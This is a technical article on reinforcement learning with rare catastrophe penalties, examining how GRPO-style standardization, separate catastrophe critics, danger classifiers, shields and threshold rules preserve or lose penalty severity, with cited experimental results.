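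None of their runs removed the standardization, so the attribution rests on analysis, which has two problems. They say that advantages diverge as the answers in a group approach equal length, but no standardized advantage in a group of 16 can exceed $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$. The formula instead implies that the advantages don't shrink along with the penalty. The direction of the effect is also doubtful, because their analysis assumes a penalty that grows with length. The penalty in their reward formula is $\beta(1-\ell/L)$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ the maximum, so it is largest for short wrong answers and should discourage brevity.

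Three runs with the penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without any penalty on wrong answers, so this is weak evidence that the penalty was the cause. A broader comparison provides stronger evidence, because all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six without it. However, these methods also differed in other ways. The study is good evidence that a small reward term can accompany a large failure under GRPO, but it remains an inference that standardization caused the failure.

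### The case for standardizing

Like reward clipping on Atari, standardizing lets one learning rate work for prompts with very different score ranges. No advantage in a group can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, so a single faulty score can't produce an enormous update.

Standardizing also gives more weight to rare successes. When one answer in eight is right, dividing by the standard deviation raises the right answer's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, while a version without the division stalled.

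Liu, Chen and colleagues object to this extra weight, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. It makes questions the model almost always or almost never solves count for more than those it solves half the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, argues that the useful information comes from the evenly split questions. Bay and Yearick calculated that standardizing raises extreme prompts' share of the gradient on Big-Math from 13.9% to 24.7%.

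Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops the division by answer length, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance and made wrong answers substantially shorter. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Its rewards were also only 0 or 1, so they didn't distinguish degrees of severity.

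A direct test of removing only the standard deviation turned out badly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They averaged five runs per method:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
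| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model never learned the required format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that standardizing magnifies small differences in format when all the answers in a group are equally correct. Either way, dropping the division to preserve a large penalty may stop the model from learning other necessary behavior that earns only small rewards.

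### Standardizing each reward separately

GDPO, the third method in that comparison, standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. It was designed to avoid a loss of information much like the loss of severity. Suppose the model gives two answers, each of which can earn up to two rewards of 1. GRPO converts the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all to (−0.71, +0.71), although the answers differ by two rewards in the second pair and by one in the others. GDPO converts (0, 2) to (−1.41, +1.41).

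The same idea can help with catastrophes if the designer separates the harm from the task reward. Let $R$ be the task reward and let $C$ be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The ordinary approach combines them into $S = R - MC$ and standardizes the result. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show what this does to the weights. Writing $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ for the separately standardized signals, the combined advantage is

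$$\hat A = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R - \frac{M\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C.$$

As $M$ grows, $\sigma_S$ approaches $M\sigma_C$, so the weight on harm approaches 1 and the weight on the task approaches 0. In the earlier group with four right answers, raising $M$ from 10 to 10,000 increases the harm weight from 0.94 to 1.00 and reduces the task weight from 0.14 to 0.00015, so the larger penalty mainly removes the task from the update.

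Standardizing each term before weighting it avoids this. The advantage is then $w_R Z_R - w_C Z_C$, and the designer can make $w_C$ as large as they want. In the bridge example, with $w_R = 1$, groups of eight and half the episodes crossing, the average update points away from the bridge once $w_C$ exceeds about 700.

#### When the weight is missing or ineffective

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) also standardizes each reward separately but gives all of them equal weight, to stop the reward with the largest variance from dominating. In one test, a Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese with rewards for accuracy and readability. GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example the output contained no Japanese. MO-GRPO scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A separate language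 model rated MO-GRPO's translations better than the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any one reward by a positive constant leaves MO-GRPO's ranking of answers unchanged. This invariance is intended, and it helps when a reward's scale is arbitrary, but it also means that changing a catastrophe penalty $M$ from 10 to 10,000 does not affect the ranking.

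GDPO allows weights, but its last step standardizes the weighted sum over the whole batch, which can cancel their effect. With 512 groups of eight bridge episodes and $w_C = 10{,}000$, about 13% of batches contain no collapse. Those batches have a small standard deviation and therefore large updates, and the average update again favours crossing.

Reward weights can also have little effect for other reasons. In a mathematics task, Liu, Dong and colleagues reduced the weight on a reward for short answers from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On one benchmark, this changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, probably because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. A designer could likewise give the task reward only if no catastrophe occurs. This would prioritize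 avoiding catastrophe but would not represent its severity. In the bridge example, a collapse would earn no reward instead of a large penalty, so the agent would cross.

### Ways to keep severity

The table compares the alternatives on the restaurant and cleaning-product prompts, giving the advantage of the worst answer in each group of eight. For batch scaling, the two groups are in a batch of 64 whose other groups have negligible variance.

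| Method | Worst reward −10 | Worst reward −10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | −8.75 | −8,750 |
| Batch standard deviation | −0.02 | −21 |
| Separate harm signals, weights 1 and 1,000 | −2.65 | −2,650 |

Dropping the division preserves the ratio exactly but restores the huge, noisy updates that standardizing was meant to prevent, and a limit on the gradient norm would shrink them again. Dividing every advantage by a fixed constant keeps the same ratio with more manageable numbers. PPO's limit on policy changes, which GRPO shares, is another obstacle. Once the probability of an answer with a negative advantage has fallen by a set fraction, the limit removes that answer's contribution to the update. If the model takes several steps on the same batch, answers with either penalty can reach the limit.

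Batch scaling subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) explains that group scaling gives the same sum of squared advantages to every group whose answers receive different rewards, while batch scaling makes that sum proportional to the group's share of the reward variance. The disastrous answer therefore keeps its weight relative to the rude one. But the advantages in a batch with a catastrophe are still scaled down relative to those in a batch without one, as in PPO.

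Separate harm signals work only if the designer defines one for each level of harm. With a single harm score from 0 to 10,000, GRPO would remove the difference between the two prompts by standardizing the score within each group.

None of the language-model experiments described here trained a model with harm penalties that differed by orders of magnitude. The equal treatment of mild and disastrous answers follows from the formula, but these experiments do not show how much it changes a trained model's behaviour.

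#### Target rates

Girgis and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a target, such as violations in at most 1% of episodes. Their method raises the weight on a violation when the measured rate is above the target and lowers it when the rate is below. They tested it in a gridworld where a fifth of the squares were lava and the agent also had to keep its battery charged, with a target of 1% for each kind of violation. Learning was more stable when they standardized the signals separately than when they combined them before standardizing. They also report better adherence to the limits in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with equal or better task performance. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar scheme for robots, which standardizes task rewards and safety costs separately and learns the weight on the costs.

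A target rate can express a risk budget, which a fixed penalty can't do in the bridge example. But all violations of the same kind count equally, so a designer must give disasters their own category with a much lower target. Checking such a target takes a lot of data. If the true rate is one in 10,000, about 95% of batches of 512 answers contain no violation, so their measured rate is zero.

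## Estimating catastrophe separately from ordinary reward

Critics can also keep harm apart from the task reward. One critic estimates the ordinary return $Q_R(s,a)$, with the penalty left out. Another, the catastrophe critic, estimates the probability of catastrophe $Q_C(s,a)$ from a signal that is 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. The penalty enters only when the agent compares actions:

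$$Q(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) - M\,Q_C(s,a)$$

Expected values add up, so the sum equals the value that a single critic would learn:

| | Ordinary return | Probability of catastrophe | Combined value at $M = 10{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing | 0.999 | 0.001 | −9.001 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The effective penalty is the full 10,000, but $M$ no longer determines the scale of the regression. Once the catastrophe critic has learned that the probability of collapse is 0.001, its error is about 1 after a collapse and 0.001 after a success, whether $M$ is 500 or a million.

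In longer tasks, both critics must evaluate the same policy. Suppose a road leads to a place where the agent can choose between the bridge and the detour. If the ordinary critic bases its estimate on the more rewarding choice there and the catastrophe critic bases its estimate on the safer one, the road seems worth 0.999 at no risk. No policy achieves that, and the best one earns 0.5. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* avoids this by training every critic on the policy the agent follows. The estimates then apply only to that policy, so a designer who changes $M$ has to train further to learn how the agent will perform.

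If the catastrophe estimate is discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$, a catastrophe that is certain to happen in 100 steps has an estimate of 0.37, and the combined value is the same as a single critic's. Without discounting, the estimate is the true probability of 1, but subtracting $M$ times that probability from a discounted return gives distant catastrophes more weight than they had in the original objective.

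### The accuracy that remains necessary

Multiplying by $M$ turns an error of 0.001 in the catastrophe critic into an error of 10. An error of one percentage point, small enough for most uses of a classifier, would shift the value of crossing by 100.

When values are stored in a table and both critics use the same learning rate, their combined value falls after each collapse and recovers exactly as a single critic's estimate does. Separation helps by letting the designer give the catastrophe critic a lower learning rate. At 0.00002, random fluctuations in the combined value have a standard deviation of about 1, while the ordinary critic can still learn at 0.01. The catastrophe critic still has to average over about 100,000 crossings.

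In a neural network, the catastrophe critic's small errors keep a single collapse from disrupting the shared features, but they also make the risk easy to neglect. Leaving out collapses raises the average loss of a single squared-error critic by about 50 over that of an accurate one, but the difference for a catastrophe critic is only 0.0000005. Learning the risk therefore does very little to reduce the loss of a network that also has other functions to fit.

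Cross-entropy is a better loss than squared error for estimating small probabilities. Estimating 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.001 increases the expected squared error by the same amount as estimating 0.4991 when it is 0.5. With cross-entropy, the first mistake increases the expected loss about 870 times as much as the second.

The noise also returns in the policy update if the policy gradient uses sampled outcomes. The algorithm then multiplies each collapse by $M$ before computing the update, so each collapse again contributes about −5,000 to the gradient. Using the catastrophe critic's estimate instead removes that sampling noise but multiplies any error in that estimate by $M$.

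### Raising the penalty weight during training

*Value Function Decomposition* describes the walking robot whose failure penalties held back its forward movement. It trains the robot with SAC-D, a version of soft actor-critic that has a separate value output for each part of the reward. The weights are applied only when these outputs are added together, so raising the failure weight from 0.01 to 1 did not rescale the training targets for the failure output. A critic with a single output for the total reward would have had to relearn its estimates as the weight changed.

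The researchers chose this remedy after measuring each component's influence, meaning how much removing it from the sum alters the policy's preferred change of action. The failure penalty had far more influence than the reward for moving forward early in training, but the reward had more influence later.

The schedule is a modest success. It improved forward progress over the first 200,000 gradient steps, but the agent eventually learned a good policy without it. Its exact pace is also unclear. After a short warm-up, the published formula is

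$$w(t) = \tanh\big(0.0004\,(t - 100)\big),$$

which reaches 0.999 after about 10,000 steps, whereas the text puts the approach to 1 at about a million.

In the bridge example, such a schedule would let the catastrophe critic learn the risk while the weight is low and the agent still crosses. The agent could then switch to the detour based on an accurate estimate. But collecting the data for that estimate involves causing collapses, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

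#### When separation made training less stable

Across eight control tasks, SAC-D usually matched soft actor-critic, but it did much worse on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Failures that ended an episode were rare in Ant, so the replay buffer contained few of them, and each one produced a very large critic error. The researchers suggest that a single critic is less affected because the rewards for movement and the costs of control partly cancel. The gap narrowed considerably when they removed early endings from the task.

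Ant had no explicit failure penalty. The large errors came from the future rewards and costs cut off when an episode ended early, so a catastrophe critic with targets between 0 and 1 would not have prevented them.

CAGrad, which gives less weight to component gradients that are large and conflict with the others, also restored performance on Ant, but it cut training speed on another task from 142 to 26 steps per second.

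Separate critics can also make impossible predictions. In a lunar-landing task, the estimated value of crash penalties sometimes rose above zero, although penalties can only lower the return. At $M = 10{,}000$, an estimated catastrophe probability of −0.001 would give the agent a bonus of 10. The researchers fixed the sign by limiting the targets and penalizing positive estimates. This made the predictions easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned. When the critic estimates a probability, a sigmoid output prevents negative estimates because it always lies between 0 and 1.

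### A model of imminent danger

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* uses a classifier instead of a second value function. The classifier, a danger model $F(s)$, predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states within that radius in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. Each training batch draws half its states from each buffer. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep every state added to it, which protects the model from forgetting them.

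DQN then learns from a target that includes a penalty for predicted danger:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When a catastrophe ends the episode, the critic's target is $r - \lambda$, which still includes the penalty, so a fear factor of 10,000 would bring back the original scale problem. The experiments used a fear factor of 40 in Adventure Seeker, the toy task on a hill, and 0.5 in Atari games.

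Sampling half the batch from each buffer also removes information about frequency. Suppose an agent always crosses the bridge and the classifier sees only the entrance. Both buffers contain the same state, so the model outputs 0.5 whether the bridge collapses once in 1,000 crossings or once in 100,000. That output is adequate for a warning but not for weighing the risk against a reward. A designer who knows the true ratio of danger states to safe states can correct it by multiplying the odds $F/(1-F)$ by that ratio. For the original bridge, this changes 0.5 to 0.001.

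#### Bounds on the lost reward

Adding a fear penalty changes the task, so the paper bounds how much ordinary reward the agent can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy visits the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$. With a perfect danger model, the policy trained with the penalty then earns an average reward per step at most $\lambda\epsilon$ below the best possible.

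The proof starts with the best policy for the original task, which loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ when the fear penalty is added. The best policy for the penalized task does at least as well on that task, and removing the penalty can only raise its reward, so its reward on the original task is within $\lambda\epsilon$ of the best possible. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because rewards never exceed 1. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes.

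A further theorem covers a danger model learned from $N$ labelled states. When the agent plans with the task's own discount factor, the average loss relative to using a perfect model is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, of order

$$\lambda\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of danger models is. Making the fear factor 100 times as large requires about 100 times as many labelled states for the same guarantee. This is the usual rate when some model in the class makes no mistakes. No such model exists for the bridge, because the same entrance sometimes leads to a collapse but usually doesn't.

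#### Results with the danger model

The fear radius had to be large enough for the agent to react. In Cart-Pole, with a radius of 5 steps, some runs survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the model signalled danger only in the last 5 moves, when the pole could no longer be saved. The researchers therefore used a radius of 20. They also raised the fear factor gradually from zero, which made training more stable.

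They then tested three Atari games and counted every lost life as a catastrophe. The agent with the danger model earned more reward than plain DQN in all three. It also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but about as many in Seaquest. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, plain DQN scored nothing over several thousand episodes, while the agent with the danger model learned to cross. These results suggest that the danger model helps learning, but a lost life is only a moderate setback, so they provide little evidence about a rare catastrophe with $M = 10{,}000$.

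### A penalty critic with the weight inside its target

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studied agents with a safeguard that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions lead to the same safe action, so the agent cannot tell from its reward which of them was nearly safe. One remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the chosen action $u$ and the safe action $u_{\text{safe}}$.

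In one version, a separate critic learned the discounted sum of these penalties, and the policy update subtracted its gradient from that of the task critic. But the penalty factor $w$ was already part of the penalty critic's target:

$$y = w\,\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, Q_{\text{pen}}(s',u')$$

Markgraf and colleagues report that $w$ strongly affected how stably this critic learned. These are the average returns with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, over seven training runs:

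| Task | No penalty critic | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −10.5 | −8.7 | −7.6 | −9.6 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −66.3 | −62.5 | −53.5 | −54.2 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −51.3 | −31.7 | −31.0 | −36.1 | −42.0 |
| Building energy | −26.5 | −14.6 | −12.7 | −14.4 | −12.6 |

The penalty critic helped at every setting, but the best factor varied between tasks. On the quadrotor, only the larger factors gave stable critic losses and fewer interventions by the safeguard. On the navigation task, a small factor worked best. The quadrotor result suggests that larger targets are not the whole problem, since larger factors would then have been worse there too. The factor also changes the policy, and therefore the data the critic learns from. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of target size.

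Multiplying the critic's output by $w$, instead of its target, would have kept the regression's scale the same for all four factors. The largest factor is only 20 times the smallest, so the reason to do this is stronger with a penalty of 10,000.

Adding the penalty to the ordinary reward sometimes worked much worse than estimating it with a separate critic. On the pendulum, the return fell from −13.2 at $w = 0.1$ to −45.5 at $w = 2$ when the penalty was added to the reward. The separate critic may not account for the whole difference, because the safeguard was part of the policy in that version but part of the environment when the penalty was added to the reward. Markgraf and colleagues found the two versions equivalent for A2C, which learns only the value of each state and computes advantages from sampled rewards.

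### Dead ends and shields

A catastrophe may become inevitable long before it happens, as in the irrecoverable states that Thomas and colleagues described. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) calls such states dead ends and proposes using a separate value function to limit how often an exploring agent takes actions that lead to them.

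Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied the idea to hospital records. Their critic $Q_D$ receives −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Under optimal learning, $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of a bad ending that any later treatment can achieve. In a dead end it is exactly 1, however far off the ending is. They then cap the probability of choosing an action:

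$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end may therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time.

Fatemi and colleagues analyzed records of patients with sepsis and concluded that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. The value estimates also reflected serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the recorded clinical interventions. Because these findings come from past records, they don't establish that choosing treatments based on the critic's estimates would have saved anyone. Fatemi and colleagues also warn that critics tend to overestimate values, which here means that some dangers go undetected.

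The lowest achievable risk can be lower than the risk under the current policy. At a junction before the bridge, an agent that always crosses faces a risk of 0.001, but the lowest achievable risk is 0 because the detour is still available. To value the agent's own policy, a weighted sum must use the risk under that policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the safest policy to set the boundary between safe and unsafe states, because judging states by the task policy can make an agent too cautious.

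#### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained a safety critic for options, which are actions that last several steps. In their simulated city, an option drives the agent to the next intersection. A set of safety rules gives the probability that each single step is safe, and the critic learns the probability that the whole manoeuvre is safe. Its target is

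$$y = P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big],$$

where $o$ is the option and $\beta$ is the probability that it ends in $s'$. All targets lie between 0 and 1. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results to sum to 1, so no penalty is needed.

The agent earned 1 for reaching its goal. During school hours, pedestrians blocked the shortest route. For comparison, Ascari and colleagues also trained agents with the same options and a fixed penalty per violation, using five runs for each penalty:

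| Penalty | Return, large map | Violations, large map | Return, small map | Violations, small map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 144 | 0.69 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 147 | 0.68 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 139 | 0.70 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 147 | 0.70 | 94 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 145 | 0.68 | 99 |

On the large map, the same kind of agent reached the goal reliably when there was no penalty, but even the smallest penalty was enough to stop it from doing so. Increasing the penalty tenfold had little further effect on violations. This behavior resembles that of the walking robot that stood still to avoid falling. None of the penalties exceeded the reward for reaching the goal, so the sweep does not cover catastrophe penalties.

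With a safety critic trained in advance, the shielded agent had almost no violations on the large map and still reached the goal. When it learned the critic during training, it had 87% fewer violations than the unpenalized agent. On the small map, it had 99% fewer violations than the penalized agent with the critic trained in advance, and 79% fewer with the critic learned during training. However, the shielded agent had an advantage because it also received correct safety rules and noise-free sensor readings.

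Ascari and colleagues raised their network's sigmoid output to a power of 2 or 4, which makes very small safety probabilities easier to represent. At the bridge, the probability of catastrophe is the small one, so the power would have to apply to that instead. With a power of 4, the network can represent a probability of 0.001 with a pre-sigmoid output of −1.5 instead of −6.9.

Neither the shield nor the cap would keep an agent off the bridge. The shield lowers a 50% crossing rate to 49.975%, and the cap allows the agent to cross 99.9% of the time. Both methods work best when a dangerous action is very likely to end badly, and neither accounts for how much worse the catastrophe is than an ordinary failure.

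### Weighted sum, threshold or strict priority

An agent with an ordinary critic and a catastrophe critic can choose its action in several ways. With a weighted sum, it picks the action with the highest ordinary return minus $M$ times the risk. With a threshold, it excludes every action whose risk exceeds a limit and picks the one with the highest ordinary return from the rest. With strict priority, it picks the action with the lowest risk and uses ordinary return only to break ties.

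| Rule | Value the designer sets | Original bridge | Sturdier bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | $M = 10{,}000$ | detour | cross |
| Threshold | maximum risk of 0.0001 | detour | cross |
| Strict priority | none | detour | detour |

Of these rules, only the weighted sum needs a value for $M$, and only it allows a larger reward to justify a larger risk. If the reward for crossing the original bridge were 100, the weighted sum for crossing would be about 90, so that rule would choose the bridge, while the threshold would still rule it out. If the catastrophe critic starts at zero, all three rules choose the bridge until the first collapse.

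A threshold suits a designer who can state an acceptable risk of catastrophe but not how much ordinary reward would offset one. The critic then only has to tell whether each action's risk exceeds the limit. In the original bridge example, it could underestimate the risk almost tenfold and still rule out crossing. The rule needs a fallback, such as choosing the least dangerous action, for states where every action exceeds the limit.

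Constrained methods, like the target rates of Girgis and colleagues, often learn a multiplier that replaces $M$. The cost critic estimates expected violations, so its targets don't include the multiplier. But the multiplier still affects the policy update, and its step size can matter a lot. In Ascari and colleagues' tests on the large map with a cost limit of zero, a step size of 0.01 gave a return of 0.61 and 817 violations. Raising it to 0.15 cut violations to 206, but the agent never reached the goal.

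As $M$ grows without limit, a weighted sum becomes strict priority for avoiding catastrophe. The intrinsic-fear paper describes a proposal of this kind by Hans and colleagues (2008), which uses tables of values and minimizes the probability of a fatal outcome instead of maximizing expected return. Under strict priority, ordinary reward affects the choice only when risks tie, and learned estimates almost never tie exactly. If two harmless actions have estimated risks of 0.0000001 and 0.0000002, the agent takes the first, even if the second has a far higher expected return. Treating small differences as ties would prevent this, but the designer would have to choose the threshold.
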